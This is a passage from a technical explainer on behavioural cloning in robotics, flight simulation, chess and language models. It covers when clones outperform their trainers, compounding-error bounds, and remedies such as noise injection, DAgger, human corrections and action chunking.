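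For the Split-S, the clone trained on the best 90% of examples did best. All five of its runs were of similar quality, and four would have ranked among the best quarter of the volunteers' examples. For the Immelmann, results improved as the team removed the worst examples, until only the best 75% remained. The clone trained on the best 60%, fewer than 100 examples, did worse. For the Half Cuban Eight, training on the best 60% gave the best scores, but that clone would begin the manoeuvre only at close to 200 knots. The volunteers had needed only 140, and the aircraft's top speed was 240. The filtering had apparently removed the variety the clone needed to learn to start at lower speeds, so the team chose the clone trained on the best 75% instead.

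Freitas and colleagues conclude that some clones outperformed the pilots they had learned from, and they call this the clean-up effect. They also warn that five runs are too few for advanced statistics. The Split-S result could be due to chance. A clone no better than a randomly chosen example from the volunteers would have at least four of five runs in the best quarter 1.6% of the time, but the team tested twelve clones, and the chance that at least one of twelve such clones would do this is about 17%. The five runs also started in similar conditions, so they may be closer to one run repeated five times than to five separate tests.

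Another explanation for the good scores is that the team used the same measurements to choose the training examples and to judge the clones. Removing the worst quarter of the examples raises their average quality before any fitting, so the filtered clones had an advantage over the volunteers as a group even without any mistakes being outvoted. The clones trained on all the examples are a better test. For the Half Cuban Eight, that clone came close to the one the team chose but was less consistent. The clones were also compared with a mixed group that included beginners, and it is easier to beat the typical run in such a group than to beat its best pilot.

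### Chess players and the model that learned from them

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, set the harder standard. They say that a clone *transcends* its trainers if its average reward is higher than that of the best of them:

R(clone) > max(R(f₁), R(f₂), …, R(f_k)).

Here f₁ to f_k are the policies of the k trainers, and R is a policy's average reward over the test states. The clone never receives the reward during training.

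The first result is negative. Assume that every trainer is equally likely to have labelled any given state and that the data is unlimited. The policy with the lowest log loss is then the average of the trainers' policies, and if the clone draws its actions from it, its reward is the average of their rewards:

R(clone) = (R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(f_k)) / k.

An average can't be higher than the largest number in it. A clone of three trainers who are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time is right 70% of the time. Under these assumptions, the clone can't outperform its best trainer without a change in how it chooses from its probabilities.

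Lowering the temperature is such a change. Zhang and colleagues proved that the clone outperforms its best trainer at all sufficiently low temperatures exactly when always taking the most likely action would do so. They give two cases where this holds. In one, a single trainer usually acts perfectly but sometimes picks an action at random, which is the old clean-up effect. In the other, each trainer is perfect in one part of the task and acts at random everywhere else.

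The second case works even if very few trainers know the right action. Suppose ten trainers choose among ten actions in a state that only one of them understands. That trainer always picks the right action, and the other nine pick it a tenth of the time. On average, the right action gets a probability of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and each wrong action gets 0.09. The right action is the most likely because the nine trainers spread their guesses evenly. If five of the nine shared the same wrong idea instead, that wrong action would be much more likely than the right one.

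To test the theory, the team trained networks called ChessFormers on games from the website Lichess, which recorded about a billion games from January to October 2023. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. Chess ratings estimate strength from results, and under the usual formula a player rated 200 points above the opponent should score about 76%. The networks had 50 million weights and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The team did not give them a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

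The team rated each ChessFormer by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess program. A ChessFormer lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. To make the ratings comparable with those of human players on Lichess, the team first had the three Stockfish levels play several hundred games on the site against Maia, a set of networks cloned from human players. The levels were rated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140.

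At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1300 reached a rating of around 1500 and ChessFormer 1000 nearer 1450, both well above the rating of any player in their data. A player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts. The comparison between temperatures is the most convincing part of the experiment, because the network and its training were identical and only the rule for choosing a move differed.

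Zhang and colleagues also looked for the moves that accounted for the better play at the low temperature. They took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at that temperature against the weakest Stockfish level. For every move, they drew 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised this chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%, but in some positions the gain was over 5 points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

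This is consistent with a weak player who plays reasonably for most of the game and then blunders at a critical moment. Different players blunder in different ways, so the sound move is still the most common choice. In one published example, Black's rook stands in front of the queen and only one move avoids a heavy loss. As the temperature falls, the network converges on that move.

After about move 15, there are rarely several recorded choices to count as "votes", because nearly every position in the data is unique. The network has to treat different positions as similar and combine what players did in them. The team found signs of this in the network's internal features, which grouped positions by which side was winning. The effect therefore depends on how well the clone generalises, as well as on how the players' mistakes are distributed.

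ChessFormer 1500 did not play better than the strongest players in its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. Players rated 1500 may lack ideas that most of their peers also lack. The team found that players' moves in common positions varied most in the data up to 1000 and least in the data up to 1500. This fits the explanation but is limited evidence for it, because the measurement covers three data sets and only positions that occur often, which are mostly openings and endgames. The team also proposed the explanation after seeing the failure.

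In another of the paper's tests, several language models scored better at lower temperatures when answering questions about Wikipedia articles. This test can't show transcendence, because there is no score for the people who wrote the models' training data. Zhang and colleagues also write that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts couldn't devise.

### Trainers who know different things

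*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, examines what else a mixed group of trainers can contribute. The team invented a large collection of facts about fictional people, places and things, so that no language model could know them beforehand. They gave each simulated trainer a version of this collection with some facts right and others wrong. They then generated short paragraphs of facts from each trainer's version and trained language models on them.

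With 100 trainers who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. For a given fact, about 20 of the trainers give the right answer. The other 80 are wrong in different ways, so far fewer than 20 agree on any one wrong answer. The right answer is therefore the most common one. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the trainers' 20%, as expected from Zhang and colleagues' first result.

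Real people often share their misconceptions, and then the most common answer may be wrong. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still do better than every trainer if people talk more about what they know. They call this *skill selection*. For two trainers a and b, the following condition has to hold:

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0.

For a given state, r_a and r_b are the rewards the two trainers would earn, and g_a and g_b are their shares of the recordings of that state. The condition requires that, at least on average, the trainer who would earn more in a state also supplies more of that state's recordings.

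Suppose one chess player is right 90% of the time in openings and 50% in endgames, and another has the opposite strengths. Over equal numbers of openings and endgames, each is right 70% of the time. If each supplies half the recordings of openings and half those of endgames, a clone that samples from the fitted probabilities is also right 70% of the time. If each instead supplies 80% of the recordings for the part they play better, the clone is right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of cases. It beats both players without a lower temperature. Zhang and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't apply, because it assumes that all trainers contribute equally to every state.

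In the experiment, each simulated trainer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough trainers, the model became almost perfect, and its accuracy rose as the trainers kept more strictly to the subjects they knew. Behavioural cloning for robots or aircraft seldom has this advantage, because the operators usually all record the same tasks, whether they are good at them or not. A team could gain this advantage by giving each operator the tasks they do best.

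The third possibility is *skill generalisation*, in which the model answers questions that no trainer could. For example, one trainer might know which city a person was born in, and another might know which country that city is in. The model is then asked which country the person was born in. This was much harder. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common suitable answer, reached about 20%. The trained model reached 34%, or 37% when the team phrased the facts in more varied ways. Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it could write down the intermediate step, in this case the city. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into skill selection, because for each step, some trainer knows the answer.

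These results seem to contradict the advice of the 1990s, when, according to Urbančič and Bratko, all the researchers warned against learning from a mixture of operators. The difference is mainly in the kind of choice the policy has to make. In chess it picks one move from a list, and a sound move is usually still sound if a different player makes it. In flying it has to set several controls together. If pilots correct their altitude in different ways, choosing the most common setting for each control separately can produce a combination that none of them would use.

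### Too few examples and rare decisions

The chess results came from huge numbers of games and players. There is far less data for cloning one outstanding player. *CHSM8* (2026) started with a network rated 1890, which had been trained on the moves of 26 million games. It then made separate clones of 14 players, ten of today's best and four historical ones, by training the network further on each player's games. Only about one thousand to ten thousand games were available per player, so the training had to go through the same games repeatedly.

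For 13 of the 14 players, the clone predicted moves in unseen games better than the original network did, though by at most 3.2 percentage points. But all the clones stayed within 40 rating points of the original network, far below the players they copied. *CHSM8* aimed to imitate each player's moves rather than play as well as possible, so this isn't a failure by its own standard, but it shows that a better trainer doesn't automatically make a better clone. A top player's best moves depend on calculating what will happen next, and a few thousand games are apparently not enough for a network to learn this by predicting moves. Here the clone's own errors outweigh the trainer's, and choosing the most likely move can't remove an error that the clone makes consistently.

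The number of recordings per state matters on smaller tasks too. With 100 demonstrations, a situation that arises in one run out of fifty will appear about twice. If the trainer is right 80% of the time, there is a 36% chance that at least one of the two recorded actions is wrong. The clone then has no correct majority to follow and may generalise from more common states that require a different action. Average performance may hardly suffer, because such states are rare, but they can include states where a mistake causes a crash.

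Always taking the most likely action can also remove a rare action that is correct. Suppose a Minecraft player waits about twenty frames beside a furnace before pressing a key, and nothing on the screen shows when to press it. In each frame, the fitted policy gives waiting a probability of about 95% and the key press about 5%. A clone that samples from these probabilities will eventually press the key, but one that always takes the most likely action will wait forever. A learning program can't determine from the recordings alone whether an action that occurs 5% of the time is a slip or a necessary step. Developers therefore often choose a temperature between 0 and 1, and have to find a good value by watching how the clone performs.

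## How small errors carry the clone into unfamiliar states

Averaging out a trainer's scattered mistakes makes a clone steadier in states that the demonstrations cover. But the clone makes mistakes of its own, and each one changes the next state. A car that steers slightly too far to the right ends up slightly too close to the kerb. If the trainer never drove there, the recordings contain no example of how to get back. The clone's next action is then less reliable and may take the car even further from the recorded states. This is called *compounding error*.

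The usual guarantees of supervised learning assume that training and test examples come from the same source. Behavioural cloning violates this assumption because the clone learns from states that the trainer reached but has to act in states that it reaches through its own actions. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

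### What a single slip can cost

Suppose a clone has a 0.001 chance of slipping at each step. After a slip it never finds its way back, so that step and all later ones are lost. The chance that the clone has slipped by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Over a horizon of H steps, the average number of lost steps is therefore

(1 − 0.999) + (1 − 0.999²) + … + (1 − 0.999ᴴ).

A second clone slips equally often but recovers at once, so each slip costs one step:

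| Steps in the run | Lost if the clone never recovers | Lost if the clone recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

If the run doubles from 100 to 200 steps, the first clone loses almost four times as many steps. It has twice as many chances to slip, and each slip leaves on average twice as many steps to lose. In very long runs this growth slows down, because a clone can't lose more steps than the run has.

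Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this picture into a general bound. Let ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_H be the probabilities that the clone's action differs from the trainer's at each step, measured in states from the trainer's own runs, and let ε be their average. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the trainer would have done, so it is still in a state the trainer could have reached. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is therefore at most εₜ. At most H − t + 1 steps are then affected, counting the mistake itself. If each costs at most 1, the clone's extra cost is at most

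ε₁ × H + ε₂ × (H − 1) + … + ε_H × 1 ≤ H × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H) = H²ε.

Ross and Bagnell write the horizon as T, so researchers usually call this the T²ε bound. For the clone in the table, it gives 10 lost steps out of 100, about twice the real number. The clone could lose the full 10 if all its mistakes came at the start. If it had a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and none later, its average error would still be 0.001, but it would lose all 100 steps in a tenth of its runs.

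The bound is discouraging for long tasks. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds. To guarantee an average loss of no more than one step, the clone would have to differ from its trainer in at most one decision in a million. For many years, researchers therefore preferred methods in which the trainer keeps helping while the clone practises.

### Counting runs instead of steps

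The H²ε bound uses only the clone's average error per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the clone's loss need not depend on the horizon if the clone learns from complete runs by log loss and some other conditions hold. Their argument counts the runs that contain any departure from the trainer's actions.

Suppose a policy the learning program could choose would differ from the trainer's actions at least once in 5% of the trainer's runs. The chance that it matches the trainer throughout 100 recorded runs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The recordings will therefore almost certainly show that this policy is wrong, whether a run lasts 50 steps or 500.

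The share of runs with a departure is also the same whether the trainer or the clone is acting, because the two runs are identical until the first departure. A clone that would depart from the trainer in 1% of the trainer's runs therefore also does so in 1% of its own. Even if it earns nothing in those runs, it loses only 1% of the largest possible reward. Foster and colleagues arrive at the following guarantee for log loss:

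J(trainer) − J(clone) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

J is the average total reward of a run, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, and n is the number of demonstrations. |Π| is the number of policies that the learning program can choose from. With more candidates, a bad one is more likely to fit the recordings by luck. The guarantee fails with probability at most δ. The horizon doesn't appear in the formula.

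This doesn't contradict the table, which assumes a fixed slip rate. With a fixed number of demonstrations, longer runs also contain more examples. If doubling the length halves the slip rate to 0.0005, the clone that never recovers loses 9.7 steps out of 200 instead of 18.8, so its loss doubles rather than quadruples.

The result holds only if the candidate policies include the trainer's own and the policy uses the same weights at every step, as nearly all neural-network clones do. If each step has a separate policy, a longer task requires learning much more, and log|Π| grows with the horizon.

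The total reward, R, must also not grow with the horizon, H. This holds if a run earns only one point, for success at the end. If a run can earn a point at every step, R equals H, and the loss can grow in proportion to H, though still not to H².

Finally, the trainer must always take the same action in the same state. Foster and colleagues show that when the trainer acts partly at random, the error shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations. If every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon, unless no single action changes the total reward by much.

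Log loss matters less than the paper's title might suggest. Minimising the number of wrong predictions gives a similar guarantee if every candidate policy has one definite action for each state and one of them reproduces every recorded action. But if fitting stops while a small share of predictions are still wrong, the factor H can return. Log loss is less sensitive to such imperfect fitting.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure, Walker2d, and on the Atari game Beamrider. The trainers were neural networks that had learned by reinforcement learning. Each clone was a network of the same design with new random weights, so it could in principle reproduce its trainer exactly. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that longer runs could not earn more. As the horizon grew, the difference between trainer and clone hardly changed on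 Walker2d and became slightly smaller on Beamrider. The Walker2d clones did about as well when trained with squared error as with log loss.

In a third task, a small language model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, and the clone did get worse as the series grew. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since a trainer that can handle longer series is more complicated to copy. The trainer's weights were larger for longer series, which gives this explanation some support.

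### A clone that cannot represent its trainer

In these experiments, Foster and colleagues made sure that the clone could represent its trainer. In practice it often can't. If the recordings leave out something the trainer reacted to, no amount of data will bring the clone's error down to zero. If the missing information causes a slip in one step out of a thousand, the slip rate stays at 0.001 in longer runs, and the clone that never recovers does lose 18.8 steps out of 200. Foster and colleagues show that such errors can bring back the dependence on the horizon.

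Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied clones that receive less information than their trainers. They used a simulated two-legged walker, humanoid and dog. Each trainer had learned by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's complete state. The clone received only the last three observations, which did not fully determine that state. This arrangement is popular in robotics because it is easier to learn a movement with perfect information and then copy it into a policy that works from a robot's sensors.

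The team varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and again scaled the rewards so the total could not grow. The clones' losses rose strongly with the horizon, unlike those on Walker2d and Beamrider. Song and colleagues suggest that the more fundamental cause of compounding error may be the clone's inability to represent the trainer, rather than a shortage of data.

This is plausible but not settled. The two teams used different bodies and different trainers, and Song and colleagues fitted their clones with squared error. The loss function probably doesn't explain the different results, since it made little difference on Walker2d. A more direct test would use the same trainer and task and vary only how much information the clone receives.

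Song and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which the missing information can't be recovered. A sensor gives a misleading reading with probability δ, and the state changes completely at random from one step to the next. Earlier readings then contain no information about the present state, so a longer memory doesn't help the clone. The probability that the clone departs from the trainer somewhere in the run grows in proportion to δH until it levels off. A real robot with unreliable motors has a milder version of this problem, because its movements are only partly random.

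### Actions on a continuous scale

The argument about whole runs depends on the clone taking exactly the same action as the trainer. It can do this when the actions are key presses or words. When the action is a steering angle, however, the clone may choose 2.0001 degrees where the trainer chose 2, and these count as different actions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a program can learn such actions to within a tiny distance and still almost never match them exactly. Nearly every run then contains a departure, and the guarantee of Foster and colleagues no longer rules out losing the entire reward.

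Tiny differences matter if they grow afterwards instead of fading. A system is stable if the effects of a disturbance shrink by themselves. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that tiny differences can still grow when the system is stable both on its own and with the trainer at the controls.

The proof uses pairs of systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The state near the centre consists of two numbers, x and y. The demonstrations there always start with x = 0, so they show how the trainer responds to y but not to x. If nobody acts, both systems return to zero. In the first system, x would grow without y's influence, and the trainer's response to y cancels exactly that influence. The trainer compensates by also responding to x, but the demonstrations don't show how.

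A clone that copies the response to y therefore still needs a response to x. Suppose this response is a × x. In one of the pairs, each step multiplies x by

1.5 + a in the first system, or a − 0.875 in the second.

With a = −1.5, any error in x disappears immediately in the first system, but it grows by a factor of 2.375 at every step in the second. With a = 0.875, the reverse is true. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which makes the error grow by a factor of about 1.19 per step in both. An error of 0.001 would exceed 5 after 50 steps. Such an error arises easily. Some runs begin in another region, where the trainer's actions are hard to learn exactly, and a slightly wrong first action there shifts x away from zero. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not reproduce the trainer's response to y.

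In the general result, the clone's cost when it acts can be as large as a constant times 1.05ᴴ times its error on the trainer's states, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result holds for every learning procedure that uses only the recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice runs. However, the clone's average action has to change smoothly with the state, its policy has to be *Markovian* (its action depends only on the present state), and any randomness in its actions has to be the same in every state. In this example, clones that break one of these rules can avoid the exponential growth, for instance by carrying out several actions before observing the state again.

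For unstable systems, the worst-case error grows like 2ᴴ, no matter what the learning procedure is or how complicated the clone is.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their stable example. As training continued, an ordinary clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but it performed worse in actual runs. Random actions eventually did better than any of the learned policies, because their effects kept dying out in the stable system. A diffusion policy did better than plain regression.

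The example is deliberately difficult, and cloning continuous actions does not normally produce exponential growth. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and its clones showed no such growth up to 500 steps. The example doesn't violate the T²ε bound, because ε is the probability that the clone's action differs at all from the trainer's. For continuous actions this probability is usually close to 1, so the bound allows a loss at every step. Exponential growth describes how quickly a tiny difference can become large enough to cause that much loss.

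Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behavioural cloning avoids the exponential growth, even in an unstable system, if the trainer keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread out enough in every direction around the trainer's usual path. In the example with x and y, a few demonstrations starting with x slightly off zero would reveal the missing response. Many practical remedies for compounding error add demonstrations of this kind, and some of these remedies are much older than the theory.

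### Pilots who fly too well

Sammut and colleagues noticed in 1992 that a pilot good enough to keep the aircraft exactly on course provides no examples of returning to it. A less steady pilot's recordings include both drifts and corrections. A clone benefits from seeing unusual states, not wrong actions, so this need not conflict with the usual advice to record clean demonstrations. Ideally, the recordings would show a skilled pilot recovering from situations that rarely arise in skilled flying.

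At the University of New South Wales, Arentz pursued this idea in a 1994 thesis on disturbances in behavioural cloning. Turbulence in the flight simulator pushed the aircraft off course, and the pilot had to bring it back. The recordings therefore included corrections without the pilot first having to make control errors. The pilot only has to fly as usual, but the turbulence is useful only if its effects resemble those of the clone's own errors. For example, a recording of a pilot correcting a roll doesn't teach the clone how to recover from approaching the runway too high.

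ALVINN, Pomerleau's road-following network, had the same problem. People normally keep a vehicle near the middle of its lane, so the camera recorded hardly any pictures of the road from off-centre positions. Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose, but the network would then have learned to swerve unless the driver recorded only the corrections. Swerving would also have been dangerous in traffic.

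Instead, Pomerleau created the missing pictures by computer, using a method he described in 1991. A program shifted and rotated each camera picture to produce 14 more, showing the road as it would look if the van were further to one side or pointed in a slightly different direction. For each new picture, the program also calculated the steering angle that would take the van from its shifted position to the point ahead that it would have reached under the driver's own steering. With this method, ALVINN learned to steer from less than five minutes of a person's driving.

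The driver only had to drive normally. But the program needed a model of how the picture changes when the van moves, and a rule for the right correction. Both are fairly simple to write for a van on a flat road and much harder for a robot folding a towel, where a small shift of the gripper changes how the cloth hangs.

### Adding noise while the trainer acts

Noise injection deliberately reproduces, in any task, the effect that turbulence had in the flight simulator. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse a version of it in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The trainer chooses an action, and the system carries out that action plus a small random disturbance, but the recorder stores only the action the trainer chose. For example, if the trainer sets the steering to 2 degrees and the disturbance makes the car steer at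 3.5, the log records 2. A moment later the car is too far to one side, the trainer steers back, and the log gains a correction.

Storing the disturbed action instead would be a mistake, because the clone would then learn from the wrong steering as well as the corrections. Some runs should also be free of noise, because random pushes to the left and right do not always cancel out. A car may respond more strongly to one than to the other, so the noisy runs can follow a slightly different path on average. A clone trained only on those runs may learn the trainer's normal path less accurately.

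Laskey and colleagues tested a related method in 2017 called DART, which adjusts the noise to resemble the errors the clone is likely to make. In a task where people remotely controlled a Toyota robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better on average than ordinary behavioural cloning. In a humanoid simulation, the noise reduced the trainer's reward during recording by only 5%.

A fixed amount of noise may often be enough. In simulated tests by Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, fixed noise matched more elaborate methods on the half-cheetah, a running figure, once the noise was large enough. It was also more reliable than DART on a humanoid.

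Noise injection takes only one round of recording and no clone has to practise, which is a large practical advantage. But the trainer has to control a machine that doesn't move exactly as commanded. A program can do this easily, but a person finds it tiring, especially if corrections are delayed by several tenths of a second. The method also requires equipment that separates the trainer's command from the movement carried out. A remote-controlled robot arm does this, but a hand-held gripper doesn't, so the noise can't be added because the person's movement is already the action.

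### Labelling the states the clone visits

Turbulence and random noise produce only approximations of the clone's mistakes. *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects the real ones. It works as follows:

1. Record some of the trainer's runs and fit a first clone to them.
2. Let the clone perform the task and store the states it visits. In early rounds, the trainer may take some of the actions to prevent the clone from failing immediately.
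3. Ask the trainer what action it would take in each stored state. The clone's own action determined what happened next, but the label is the trainer's.
4. Add these new pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new clone to the whole collection.
5. Repeat from the second step, and at the end keep the clone that performs best.

If the clone tends to drift to the right, the second round contains many states on the right, paired with the trainer's steering back to the left. The next clone makes different mistakes, and the following round collects labels for the states they lead to. Keeping the old pairs prevents the clone from losing what it learned in earlier rounds.

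How much this helps depends on whether the trainer could still save the run after a mistake. Foster and colleagues describe this with a number μ, the largest reward that a single wrong action can cost if the trainer takes over immediately afterwards. A car that is slightly off-centre on a wide road has a small μ. On a cliff road, one wrong turn may cost the rest of the run, so μ can be as large as the total reward. If ε is the clone's error rate in the states it visits itself, its loss is at most about

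μ × H × ε.

With H = 100, ε = 0.001 and μ = 3, this is 0.3 steps, compared with the 4.9 lost by the clone that never recovers.

In their 2011 study, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell used the racing game *Super Tux Kart*. The clone steered from small pictures of the track, and a person supplied the correct steering. Each round added about 1,000 examples, roughly one lap. After 15 rounds, the clone no longer fell off the track. Clones trained on the same number of examples from the person's own laps kept falling off, and adding more of those laps hardly helped, because the person almost never came near the edge.

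DAgger also did well in experiments by Song and colleagues, whose trainers were programs that could label any number of states. Ordinary cloning was competitive on the walker but clearly worse on the humanoid and the dog. DAgger outperformed both cloning and reinforcement learning from the limited observations on all three bodies, and it took less computing time than reinforcement learning. Its losses rose somewhat with the horizon, but less than those of ordinary clones.

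Having the trainer label the states the clone visits does not give the clone information it lacks. A trainer who sees the full state may act very differently in two states that look the same to the clone's sensors, and no labels can teach the clone to act correctly in both. When Song and colleagues made the simulated motors unreliable, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger, and its advantage generally grew with the noise.

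Song and colleagues trained several trainers with different amounts of motor noise, then used DAgger to copy each into a clone with a fixed amount of training. The best clones came from trainers that had practised with more noise than the clone would face. The gain was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog. Noisier practice probably helps because it makes the trainer act more similarly in similar states, so confusing two such states does less harm.

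Foster and colleagues proved that under the conditions of their guarantee, neither DAgger nor any other method that questions the trainer can improve on ordinary cloning for every possible set of policies. Questioning the trainer can still help greatly in particular cases, even in short runs. In their example with two decisions, the trainer's first action follows a complicated pattern that takes many demonstrations to learn, but the second action can always correct a wrong first one. Ordinary cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the simple correction.

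Labelling the clone's states is unnatural for a human trainer. In the driving game, the person has to steer a car that doesn't respond to the steering wheel. People normally turn the wheel, watch how the car responds and adjust, and without this feedback their labels may be too strong, too weak or late. The clone also has to make mistakes before anyone can label the states they lead to. These mistakes do little harm in simulation, but a half-trained policy in a real car needs someone ready to take control. Laskey and colleagues found that on their simulated humanoid, the policies DAgger ran during training earned 80% less reward than the trainer, compared with the 5% reduction under DART.

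### Corrections by people

A common solution is to give the person real control. The clone acts until the person sees it getting into trouble and takes over. The recorder stores the person's actions until the clone resumes, and the next clone learns from these corrections together with the original demonstrations. In 2019, Kelly and colleagues described such a method for driving, called HG-DAgger (HG for "human-gated"). The person gets normal feedback from the car and doesn't have to label the long stretches when the clone does well.

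Robotics teams have adopted this approach widely. RoboCopilot, a 2025 system for two-armed robots, lets the operator take over mid-movement. Its controls are compliant and linked to the robot in both directions, so the operator's handles follow the robot while the clone acts. Otherwise the handles and the robot's arms could be in different positions when the operator took over, and the robot would jerk.

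Sometimes the most useful correction is a slower way to finish the task. In RaC, a 2025 method by Hu and colleagues, operators step in when the robot seems about to fail. They first move it back to a familiar state and then demonstrate the current subtask from there, so the recordings show both how to recover and how to try again. Hu and colleagues tested this on three real tasks with two-armed robots: hanging up a shirt, sealing a container with a lid and packing a takeaway box. RaC outperformed earlier methods with a tenth of the data-collection time. The clones also learned to retry, and those that made more recovery attempts succeeded more often.

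This is demanding for the operators, who have to watch the robot constantly, recognise a failure before it becomes irreversible and know which states the clone can already handle. If they take over late, the recordings contain the rescue but not the earlier action that would have made it unnecessary. Taking over too early keeps the clone from reaching the difficult states in which it needs help. Two operators may also disagree about when a movement has gone wrong, so the corrections depend on their judgement as well as their skill.

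Corrections can be combined with practice. Physical Intelligence trained its π\*0.6 policy, released in November 2025, on demonstrations, operators' corrections and the robot's own attempts, teaching it to distinguish better actions from worse ones. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These results reflect the combined effect, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the corrections. Combining the two is still sensible, because a person can demonstrate a recovery that the robot would be unlikely to find by itself, and the robot can get faster by practising the parts it already does adequately.

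## Reaction delays and predicting several actions at once

Bratko objected to ignoring the order of the recorded pairs because people act on the past and their current goal as well as the present state. People also react late, and both the 1992 flight recorder and Isaac and Sammut's later flight clones allowed for this delay. Most robot clones now predict a short series of future actions from each observation. Developers adopted this method mainly because it worked, and researchers have only recently tested why.

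### Trainers who act on the past

A trainer is *Markovian* if the probabilities of the trainer's next action depend only on the present observation:

π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) = π(aₜ | oₜ).

A trainer is non-Markovian if their actions depend on earlier observations that the clone doesn't receive. A trainer who acts on the last two camera pictures is non-Markovian for a clone that gets one picture, but not for a clone that gets both. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) consider human trainers inevitably non-Markovian, because people draw on memory and preferences that no recording contains.

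Zalar's pole recordings show the effect of memory. When the pole leaned right but was rotating back to the left, he kept pushing right in 42 of the 62 entries where he had just been pushing right, and he always kept pushing left if he had just been pushing left. A clone given only the signs of the pole's angle and rotation can't distinguish these two cases, though the exact angle might explain part of the difference.

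Even unlimited demonstrations don't solve this problem. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of a trainer who starts at a random place in a corridor, chooses left or right once, and walks to that end. Suppose the corridor has 1,000 places and the clone observes only its position. The demonstrations that pass place 300 heading right all started further left, where 30% of the starting places are. Those heading left started further right, where the other 70% are. So at place 300 the clone steps right with probability 0.3 and left with probability 0.7, and it chooses again at every step.

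On average, this moves the clone towards the nearer end, but very slowly near the middle, where it is about equally likely to move in either direction. Its average distance from the middle grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, in 1,000 steps. If it starts within 68 places of the middle, it usually doesn't reach an end in that time. The trainer always reaches an end within 1,000 steps, while the clone does so in only 1 − e⁻², or 86%, of its runs.

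Pauses are a more common example. In one of the tasks that Lazzati and colleagues studied, a person steers a robot arm to a drawer handle, stops for several steps, perhaps to check the grip, and then pulls. The observation hardly changes during the pause. Suppose the person always pulls in the tenth frame. A clone given only the current frame learns to wait with probability 0.9 and pull with probability 0.1. If it samples its actions from these probabilities, it pulls in the first frame in 10% of runs, possibly before it has a firm grip, and is still waiting after 20 frames in 12% of runs.

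### How action chunks work

A clone can reproduce such a pause by planning it in advance. An *action chunk* is a short sequence of future actions predicted from one observation. A clone that uses chunks works as follows:

1. Take the current observation oₜ.
2. Predict the next k actions, aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁.
3. Carry out the first n of them, where n is at most k, without using any new observation.
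4. Take a new observation and start again.

Training changes little, except that the target for each recorded observation is now the k actions that followed it instead of one. Two methods from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, made predicting chunks of actions standard in robotics. A typical clone might predict 20 actions and carry out ten of them, which takes half a second at 20 steps a second.

If a chunk begins just before the pause at the drawer and covers all of it, the clone can wait for the right number of frames. If the clone takes a new observation during the pause, it has to predict again how long to wait. Longer chunks make this less likely, because the clone takes a new observation only once every n steps. This also gives a slow network more time to compute.

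The disadvantage is that the clone can't react to anything during the n steps. If someone moves a cup just after the observation, the gripper keeps heading for the old position for up to half a second. Small errors cause trouble even when nobody interferes. In a simulation by Zeng and colleagues, a robot had to screw a leg into a tabletop. When clones carried out long chunks, most failures happened because the robot missed the socket or the tabletop slid away. Both failures became very rare when the clone took new observations often. As n increases, success therefore typically rises at first and then falls.

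### Testing the usual explanations

Researchers usually give three reasons why chunks help. First, a person's successive movements are related, and predicting them together preserves that relationship. Second, a clone that decides only every ten steps makes a tenth as many decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound. Third, predicting several future actions may teach the network better features.

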